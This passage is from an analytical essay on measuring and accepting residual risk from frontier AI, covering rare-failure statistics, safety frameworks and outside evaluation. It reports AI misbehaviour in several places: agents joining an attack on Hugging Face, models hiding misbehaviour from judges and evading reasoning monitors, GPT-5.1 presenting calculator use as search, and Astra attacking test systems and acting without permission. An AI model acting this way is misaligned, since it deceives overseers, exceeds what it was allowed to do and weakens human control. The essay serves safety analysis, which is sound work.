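The true rate may be far below the limit of 3 in 10,000, or even zero. But if it were exactly at the limit, about one in 20 developers who ran 10,000 trials would still see no failures. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the harm. A company could tolerate 300,000 rude answers a day, but not that many useful answers to people building a biological weapon.

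### Even odds of another clean run

A developer deciding on a release might prefer to know how likely the model is to stay clean in future. To work this out, a Bayesian statistician starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about *p* before the test, and updates it on the results. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean trials, each value gets a weight proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging the chance of *m* more clean trials over those weights gives

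(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

If *m* equals *n*, this is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or just over one half. After 10,000 clean trials, the next 10,000 are about as likely as not to include a failure. The chance that the next billion are all clean is about 1 in 100,000.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived a similar result for software, counting hours instead of trials. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50:50 chance of running for another 1,000. A program would need a billion hours of clean testing, or about 114,000 years, to have the same chance of running for another billion hours without failing, which is on the order of the reliability required of critical aircraft systems.

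Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion by a different route in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

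The uniform prior can be challenged because, before any testing, it gives a failure rate above one half the same weight as a rate below it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. Under it, 10,000 clean trials give a 71% chance of 10,000 more, and about a 1 in 300 chance of a clean billion, compared with 1 in 100,000 under the uniform prior. Under both priors, a failure in the next billion uses is almost certain, but the chances of a clean billion differ by a factor of about 300, and the test data are not enough to determine which prior is better.

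Developers have reasons to expect a low failure rate, such as having trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they could build these into the prior. But then most of the confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand, and who essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

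A good track record provides only limited reassurance. If a company's last ten models caused no disaster, the same formula with *m* = 1 gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will. Littlewood and Strigini make this calculation for methods of developing software, and add that it is probably optimistic because the new product may differ from the old ones. New frontier models differ from their predecessors mainly in being more capable, so their risk may be higher than this calculation implies.

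### Where the assumptions fail

The calculations so far assume that trials are independent, conditions stay the same, nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure, and testers recognise failures when they occur. Aircraft software meets these assumptions imperfectly, and AI models meet them much less well.

Ten thousand trials might consist of 100 scenarios run 100 times each. If failure depends mostly on the scenario, the test provides evidence closer to that of 100 trials, and the limit rises from 0.03% to 3%. Small changes in wording can matter as much. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another AI model rewrite harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways, without tricks. They estimate that one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, drew a harmful answer from the open model Phi-4 about once in a million attempts. The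 most effective rewrite drew one about once in five. A tester could have repeated the original request 10,000 times and learned almost nothing about the rewrite.

Failures can also cause one another. The about 700 OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were exchanging messages, so their decisions to join were not independent. A developer may see no failures of this kind for a long time and then see hundreds at once.

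Conditions change whenever people connect a model to new tools or use it for new kinds of work, and whenever the developer updates it. Because a repair can introduce a new fault, Littlewood and Strigini see another long run without failures as the only way to gain confidence in the repair. Strictly speaking, a developer that retrains a model after a test has to start counting failure-free operation from zero again. If a model recognises a test, the conditions differ from real use even when everything else is the same.

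Attackers do not pick prompts at random. If only one prompt in a billion gets past a model's safeguards, ordinary users will rarely stumble on it, but an attacker who finds it can reuse it every time and post it online. The rule of three therefore puts no limit on the risk of deliberate misuse. A better guide to that risk is how many hours experts need to get past the safeguards, as measured by UK AISI's testers.

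Testers also have to notice a failure when it happens. If they catch only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 6/*n*. If they miss one kind of failure entirely, no number of trials can put an upper limit on its rate.

This last problem grows as testing gets cheaper. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that take few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. Language models partly fit it, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per short conversation, three billion trials would cost $3 million, which a large company could afford. But people reading one answer a minute would need about 25,000 working years to check the results, so another AI model would have to do most of the judging. Angell and colleagues note that such judges make mistakes, and that a capable enough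 model could hide its misbehaviour from them.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument after about 20 years and described the same shift. Faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubts were now about the test equipment and the method of judging whether an output was correct. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can afford to collect. It is still severe for agents. At $10 a run, also an invented price, three billion trials would cost $30 billion.

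### Replaying real conversations

One way to improve on a plain count is to make the trials resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluations are poor predictors of how often a model will misbehave after release, because they cover too little, are unrepresentative and are easy for models to recognise as tests.

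OpenAI's alternative is to take recent conversations with an older model, delete the last reply and have the new model write its own. Automated graders then check the new replies for bad behaviour. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations across several GPT-5 models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in advance and compared them with what happened in use. Across all the models, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

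The replays were also hard for a model to tell from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of traditional evaluations. This is a considerable advance, especially because anyone with the data can check the predictions after release.

OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would occur almost 5,000 times daily. People may also ask a more capable model for different things than they asked for in old conversations. In OpenAI's analysis, however, much of the error came from imperfect simulation, which is easier to fix.

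### Forecasting from near misses

A clean test can still contain useful information about failures, because some of the queries may have come close to causing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict what will happen with many more queries. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of queries, such as 1,000 requests for dangerous information, from the same source as the queries the model will face in use.
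2. Estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour. One way is to ask the same question many times and count.
3. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. *Extreme value theory*, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods, gives reason to expect roughly a straight line.
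5. Fit the line, extend it to rarer queries, and convert the scores back into probabilities.

Suppose, for illustration, that the worst query in 100 succeeds with probability 10⁻⁴, or once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds with probability 10⁻³. A tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the straight line continues, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another quarter, to 2.25 and then to about 1.7. The worst query in 100,000 would then succeed about once in 49 attempts. A tester who asked each of the original 1,000 queries once would very probably have seen no failure.

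Jones and colleagues tested a forecasting method on Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance so they could check the forecasts against actual results. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in the narrower case of forecasting misuse at 90,000 queries from 900.

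The remaining forecasts could be very wrong. The average error for the worst query was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, whereas a simpler method based on the whole sample did so 72% of the time. This is an advantage for a safety test because an underestimate can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

In most of these experiments, the team measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were still accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. The team also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different operator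 instructions, though these answers may not match what a model does when it can act.

The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues think their forecasts could extend to such scales with only slightly more extrapolation. However, a line through ten points is weak evidence for that, and nobody has checked it against a billion queries. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test queries came from the same source as the real ones and that attackers did not adapt to the model.

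### Cheaper estimates of rare failures

The compute-intensive step in this method is estimating small probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly. Angell and colleagues first showed why this step matters by putting 313 harmful requests to small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

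They then used *importance sampling* to reduce the number of samples needed. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, and corrected for how much more likely each answer was in that version. Suppose, to simplify, that the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time, and that each of those answers is 5,000 times as likely as in the original model. The original then answers harmfully with probability 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. In their tests, the method matched the results of brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. But it requires access to the model's weights, and they tried it only on single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering.

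Outsiders who can only send prompts and read replies can instead use the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026). It starts with random prompts, keeps the fraction that produce the most extreme replies, searches nearby for prompts that produce still more extreme ones, and repeats. If it keeps a tenth each time, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The researchers needed as few as 200 evaluations, but so far they have measured only overlong and repetitive output. They also caution that the probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use, because a mathematical procedure generates the prompts.

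Unlike ordinary red-teaming, these methods estimate how often a failure occurs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding one failure from estimating its probability. A red team that finds a jailbreak has shown that an attacker could find one too, but a developer can't tell from this whether ordinary users will encounter the failure every day or never.

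### Putting numbers on a whole attack

To estimate how many people could get hurt, a developer needs a quantitative risk model of the whole attack, like the three-stage example earlier. Experts estimate the steps that can't be determined from test scores. The developer might ask them how likely a moderately skilled hacker is to get into a company's network with help from a model that solves half of a set of hacking tasks. Each expert gives a range instead of a single number, and a computer draws values from the ranges thousands of times and multiplies them.

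The final range can be very wide. Suppose a risk estimate multiplies four factors, and the top of the experts' 90% range for each is ten times the bottom. If their errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the range for the product will span a factor of about 100. With a central estimate of 0.24 successful attacks a year, the range would run from one attack in about 40 years to more than two a year. If the experts are all too optimistic or all too pessimistic on every factor, the errors don't cancel, and the range spans a factor of 10,000. Better capability tests help only a little, because removing all doubt about one of the four factors would narrow the independent case from a factor of 100 to about 54.

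These ranges are invented, but experts do make errors this large. Experts who forecast the results of Active Site's laboratory trial predicted a success rate for novices with AI that was about five times the actual rate. That forecast covered only a single, measurable step.

Such models are better for comparing risks than for estimating their absolute size. When a developer estimates how much a new safeguard reduces risk, uncertainty about the number of attackers affects both sides of the comparison and largely cancels out, unless the safeguard also deters people from trying. Developers can also use the models to find which estimates matter most. Littlewood and Strigini thought that, at the very minimum, a risk assessment that depends on software should include a check of how much the answer changes with each doubtful input, including the worst case.

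### A harm the test set does not contain

Every method so far estimates how often a failure that the testers can recognise occurs in situations like those they sampled. Open-ended review of realistic conversations can sometimes find a failure that nobody had thought of. For example, GPT-5.1 often used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search, and OpenAI found that its automated review of simulated conversations would have uncovered this before release. But this behaviour was common. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing an example.

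A developer can at least state this doubt separately. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious approach in which engineers estimate the probability that an assumption is false and count the system as failing whenever it is. Suppose testers estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe in the coming year, assuming that their test set covers every important kind of harm. If they think there is a 5% chance that it doesn't, their cautious estimate is about 5%, and running the same tests a million more times would hardly change it. To lower it, they would need to look for missing harms and add them to the test set. The 5% would itself be a guess, because counting past trials doesn't show what the testers left out.

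## Deciding how much residual risk to accept

Even with a reliable estimate of the remaining risk, a company would still have to decide whether to accept it, because no calculation can show whether a 5% risk is worth taking. At the leading AI companies, executives make that decision under a safety framework the company wrote itself. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published one.

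### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI first runs a set of automated tests on a new model. For each test, the company sets a score in advance that would suggest the model has reached a capability threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study.

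If the model has crossed a capability threshold, staff write a second report on how severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each path to harm, how well those safeguards performed in tests, and the risk that remains. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or adding safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

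A threshold turns a gradual increase in ability into a yes-or-no question. That makes a company's promise easier to check, but a model just below the threshold is hardly safer than one just above it, and test scores are too imprecise to tell the two apart. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore includes "alert thresholds", which prompt a closer look before a model reaches the level of concern. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because the company could not rule it out.

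Google DeepMind also requires a *safety case* for models that reach its critical capability levels. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases as one of the company's new processes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method to 1965, when the British nuclear industry formally introduced it.

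For a model that is good at hacking, the main claim might be that releasing it will not lead to a major cyberattack. OpenAI's framework suggests claims that could support this: the model refuses dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, monitoring catches misuse before it does unacceptable damage, and the people who get access are trustworthy. The developer has to supply evidence for each claim, such as the number of hours experts needed to find a jailbreak.

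Laying the argument out like this shows critics where to attack it and how doubts about its claims combine. If a conclusion requires four claims to be true, a reviewer who is 95% sure of each should be only about 81% sure of the conclusion, assuming the doubts are independent. Doubt shrinks when there are several independent safeguards and any one of them would be enough.

Feakins and colleagues think that research on AI safety cases omits much of the method engineers use. Engineers normally develop a safety case from the start of design until the product goes out of use. An aircraft engine's safety depends on decisions made throughout its development, and tests confirm only part of it. AI safety cases mostly concern a finished model, so they tend to amount to an argument that nobody has found a serious problem, which is weak evidence about rare harms. Feakins and colleagues also warn of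 "paper safety", where writing the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release, which is closer to engineering practice.

The release of Astra in September 2026 shows how much still depends on judgement. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

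This is good evidence that Astra was safer than Sol in those respects. But OpenAI's framework doesn't specify a sufficient refusal rate, so OpenAI relied on its own judgment that 91.5% was enough, given the other layers of protection. The result on misbehaviour also depended on the test. In UK AISI's simulated exercises, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 32% of runs, although it often described its surroundings as fabricated.

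### Who decides, and what if a competitor goes ahead

The current frameworks of the three leading developers differ mainly in how they treat competitors:

| Developer | Who decides | Residual risk it may accept | If a competitor goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No fixed level, but the company must explain whether the benefits justify the risks | It may continue. It promises to delay if necessary when it is clearly in the lead, or when all its competitors have strong safety measures |
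| OpenAI | The company's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Whatever remains once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | It may lower its safeguards if this does not meaningfully raise overall risk, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the competitor |
| Google DeepMind | The "appropriate governance function" | An "acceptable level", in proportion to the expected harm and balanced against innovation | It may count a competitor's weaker safeguards as a reason why its own release adds little risk |

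Google DeepMind's framework is the vaguest about who decides. The company's Launch Review forum approves model releases (Google, 2026). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, calls the governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement.

Anthropic and OpenAI both used to promise stricter limits on risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. In April 2025, it said it would consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a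 competitor had already released something similar, Fortune reported.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates its own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It acknowledges that the situation it fears had not yet arisen when it gave up the old promise.

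The argument is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Someone planning a cyberattack needs only one capable model, so if a poorly protected one is already available, a second adds little danger. But each company that trains a powerful model adds another chance of losing control. Suppose five companies each run an independent 2% risk of this ending in catastrophe. Four of them together create a risk of about 7.8%, and the fifth raises it to about 9.6%. Every company can truthfully say that most of the danger would exist without it, but if they all go ahead for that reason, the public faces the full 9.6%.

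Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this distinction. It lists competitors' models as a factor in judging safeguards against misuse, but not safeguards against misaligned models. OpenAI's exception covers every category it tracks, including self-improvement. Anthropic has the strictest procedure for using the argument. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company must analyse those competitors and describe its efforts to get the risk regulated. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must then approve the risk report.

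### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at finding dormant software bugs, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that Anthropic offered the model only to approved organisations.

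Test results on whether to withhold Mythos Preview were mixed. It took destructive actions much less often than earlier Claude models, but it could also complete software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. If it did what its users wanted, the danger depended on who they were, since a criminal could break in using the same bug that a company would repair. Restricting access to approved organisations gave defenders a head start, though a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen account could still have misused the model.

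Anthropic made this decision without a threshold for hacking. Its July 2026 policy sets thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, and the record of changes since February lists no dropped hacking threshold. A 2 April revision had clarified that Anthropic might withhold a model even when its formal commitments did not require it. This discretion is useful because no list of thresholds will cover every danger, but it also leaves the company free to release the next model.

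A version of the model was released generally several months later. Withholding it could only have delayed the risk, since open models catch up on hacking tasks within months.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it was not always honest with users about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to the Wall Street Journal, which Zvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from giving up too easily. Withholding this model probably meant giving up less than withholding Mythos Preview did, because GPT-6 Astra was already on the market and less than a month old.

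In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates as Critical for cybersecurity and High for self-improvement. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and released the model, so it must have judged the remaining risk acceptable even though one of its main safeguards had become less reliable.

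### A threshold met in advance

On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The policy allows this because the threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and if automated research could plausibly explain much of the increase. Doubling means that two years' progress takes one year. If models normally improve in a year as much as they would from a ninefold increase in computing power, they would have to improve as much as they would from an 81-fold increase. Anthropic revised this definition in both April and July, and concedes that it has been hard to make measurable.

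OpenAI's thresholds for the same danger are quite different. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A company could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold well before OpenAI's Critical one.

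A company has good reason to act on a forecast of acceleration, because better security and monitoring take months to build and waiting for proof would leave less time to build them. Anthropic added safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out a danger from a model it already had, and in November 2026 it acted on a forecast about models it had yet to build. If the forecast is wrong, the main downside is some unnecessary scrutiny.

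A forecast also gives a company more room to choose when to declare a threshold met. Anthropic declared this one met in the same month that METR said its August risk report had understated the acceleration. The practical consequences are limited too. Under the policy, once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get outside review if it redacts so much of a risk report that readers can't judge the conclusions. But it has to delay the model only in the situations described in the table. OpenAI released a model rated High for self-improvement in the same month, so Anthropic would have difficulty showing that it was clearly in the lead.

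### Industries that state a number

Nuclear and aviation regulators say how much risk they will tolerate. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. Aviation regulators expect any failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

Britain combines numerical limits with a duty to go further. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. A risk below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a company has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable",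 which means adding every safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In court, the company has to prove that a missing safeguard was not reasonably practicable.

To see how this rule might apply to a frontier model, suppose (with invented numbers) that another month of safety work would lower the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by 1 in 100,000. That would save ten lives on average. If a regulator values each life at $10 million, the work is worth $100 million, and the company would have to do it even if it cost a good deal more, unless the cost were grossly disproportionate. This would hold even if the risk were already "acceptable". The rule might require all developers to take on expenses like OpenAI's new monitoring system, which uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what it monitors.

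The 1 in 100,000 figure is the hard part of the calculation to estimate. Engineers can estimate such figures for a reactor because they have failure records for pumps and valves and understand how the parts interact. AI developers have little comparable data or understanding. Google DeepMind says its assessments involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it could not confidently say how large a safety margin to leave below a threshold.

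Ignorance doesn't fully explain why the frameworks omit risk estimates, though, because people inside the companies have made them. KBC reports that Anthropic researchers have put the odds that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity in the double digits, and that the company planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Publishing a number would give journalists, regulators and lawyers something to use against the company. It would also commit the company to stopping if a new estimate exceeded that number.

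### What experts think will remain

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the numbers that companies leave out. It reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025, on 24 risks over the next five years. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts considered one future in which organisations carry on as usual and another in which they adopt practical safeguards.

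The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations carry on as usual. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With safeguards, only five risks stayed above 10%, but all 24 stayed above 5%.

Taken literally, a 5% chance over five years is about 1 in 100 a year. The British regulator regards an accident that kills 50 people at a major industrial site as intolerable if it is expected to happen more often than once every 5,000 years. OpenAI uses a similar figure, more than 50 deaths, in its legal definition of severe harm, but it doesn't say how unlikely such an event has to be.

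The survey is hard to take literally for several reasons. Its definition of a catastrophe covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (which a single very destructive hurricane can cause), or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy. The figures are averages, so a minority of very worried experts could have raised them. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. The totals are also hard to believe. If all 24 risks were independent and each had exactly a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be about 71%. The risks overlap, so the true total should be lower, but experts who rate risks one at a time may not notice what their answers add up to.

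The survey is therefore poor evidence for any particular percentage, but better evidence that many specialists do not expect practical safeguards to make the remaining risk negligible. A company would need to show that the risk is negligible before treating it as an ordinary business risk.

### From unavoidable to acceptable

To justify accepting some risk from AI, developers have to show that building it now, with the best safeguards available, is better than building it later or not at all. Many developers argue that society has to accept some risk because nobody can eliminate it, but that reason is not enough on its own. A family that can't make a garden pool perfectly safe can still decide not to dig one, or wait until the children can swim.

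Those who think so often point to other technologies. Cars, vaccines and power stations all kill some people, and societies allow them because they do more good than harm. Delay has costs as well, since patients wait longer for treatments and defenders wait longer for tools that find software flaws. If a careful company stops, a less careful one may build the same thing anyway. These are serious arguments, and for limited harms they seem to me*—*

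on balance*—*persuasive. A society that banned everything with a residual risk would have no hospitals.

Irreversible harms have to be judged differently, because nobody could learn from a disaster that ended civilisation the way car makers and aviation regulators have learned from crashes. Suppose a year's delay would lower the chance of such a disaster by one percentage point. Humanity would lose one year of AI's benefits but gain, on average, 1% of all the years that would follow. If every year is worth the same, the delay is worthwhile as long as humanity could expect more than 100 further years if it avoided the disaster. People who would die during that year for want of a treatment have a strong claim against waiting, but the harm done by a delay is not by itself a reason to refuse it. The calculation changes completely, however, if competitors use the year to catch up.

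A smaller disaster could also destroy the benefits that developers want to protect. In Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*, Stuart Russell predicts that after an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl, the public would demand a shutdown and trillions of dollars of investment would be wasted. He wants developers to be required to show that their systems are safe enough, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear power.

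Most of the people exposed to the risk have also never agreed to it. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, but thought developers and governance bodies were the most responsible for dealing with the risks. AI companies mostly set their own risk limits. Power stations are also built without every neighbour's permission, but a public regulator sets the limits on the neighbours' behalf, and in Britain those limits are ten times stricter for the public than for workers.

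*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examined five company frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. None of the frameworks stated how much residual risk was acceptable or described a way to estimate it. The companies set thresholds only for dangers they could foresee and understand. Anthropic, for example, left out highly persuasive AI because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues object that poor understanding is a reason to assign a risk more uncertainty, not to leave it out.

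Some of this criticism is now out of date. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires regular reports that assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it, and OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of several kinds of harm. But neither company's framework states a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

A company could answer that any such number would be a guess, and that a precise-looking guess might mislead people more than an honest description. Collman and colleagues think a guess is still better, because outsiders can criticise it and the company can correct it. Their argument is stronger, because companies already act on a guess each time they release a model, and publishing it as a range, with its assumptions, would not mislead people. They are less convincing when they suggest that an honest estimate would show continued development to be reckless,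 since that depends on the estimate.

It is reasonable to accept some risk when the harm is limited, the benefits are real, and someone other than the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. If the harm would be an irreversible catastrophe, being unable to eliminate the risk is no reason to accept it. The developer would need good evidence that the catastrophe is very unlikely, and current tests can't provide it.

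### Slowing down

A company can delay a model instead of releasing or abandoning it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

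The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. A small effect is plausible because competitors continue to train their models and Anthropic's own researchers continue their smaller experiments. A delay by one company gives the world very little extra time.

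A six-week delay may achieve more inside the company, because that is long enough to fix known security gaps before a more capable model exists to exploit them. The forecast of two to three days does not measure that benefit. A delay can also make it easier for a competitor to slow down. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, Zvi suggested that Anthropic respond by releasing no new top-level model until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic's policy similarly promises to match competitors that can show strong safety measures. This works only if each company can verify what the others are doing, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack that information.

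The condition for ending a delay matters as well as its length. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Anthropic announced a minimum period and a month for its delay. A company that resumes on a planned date may not have finished the work. If it waits until its safeguards pass a stated test, it cannot know in advance how much the delay will cost.

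## Outside evaluators and government testing before release

A company that tests its own model and then decides whether to release it can easily judge the results too kindly. Outside evaluators can correct for this if certain conditions are met. Anthropic named four in October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators need *expertise*, including the skill to notice when a test is invalid because the model is only pretending to behave well. They need financial and operational *independence* from the company. They need direct *access* to the model's training and safeguards as well as the model itself. They also need the *freedom to publish* what they find. A fifth condition is *time*, since an evaluator with a week to read a year's records will miss most of what is in them.

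### METR's team inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR were working inside the company. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it tries to share architectural information when the stakes justify it.

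Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Five days later, METR published a review under much weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and the company could have blocked the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is to the company's credit, but the public might never hear of a review that a company blocked, so a run of uncensored reviews is weaker evidence when the company holds a veto.

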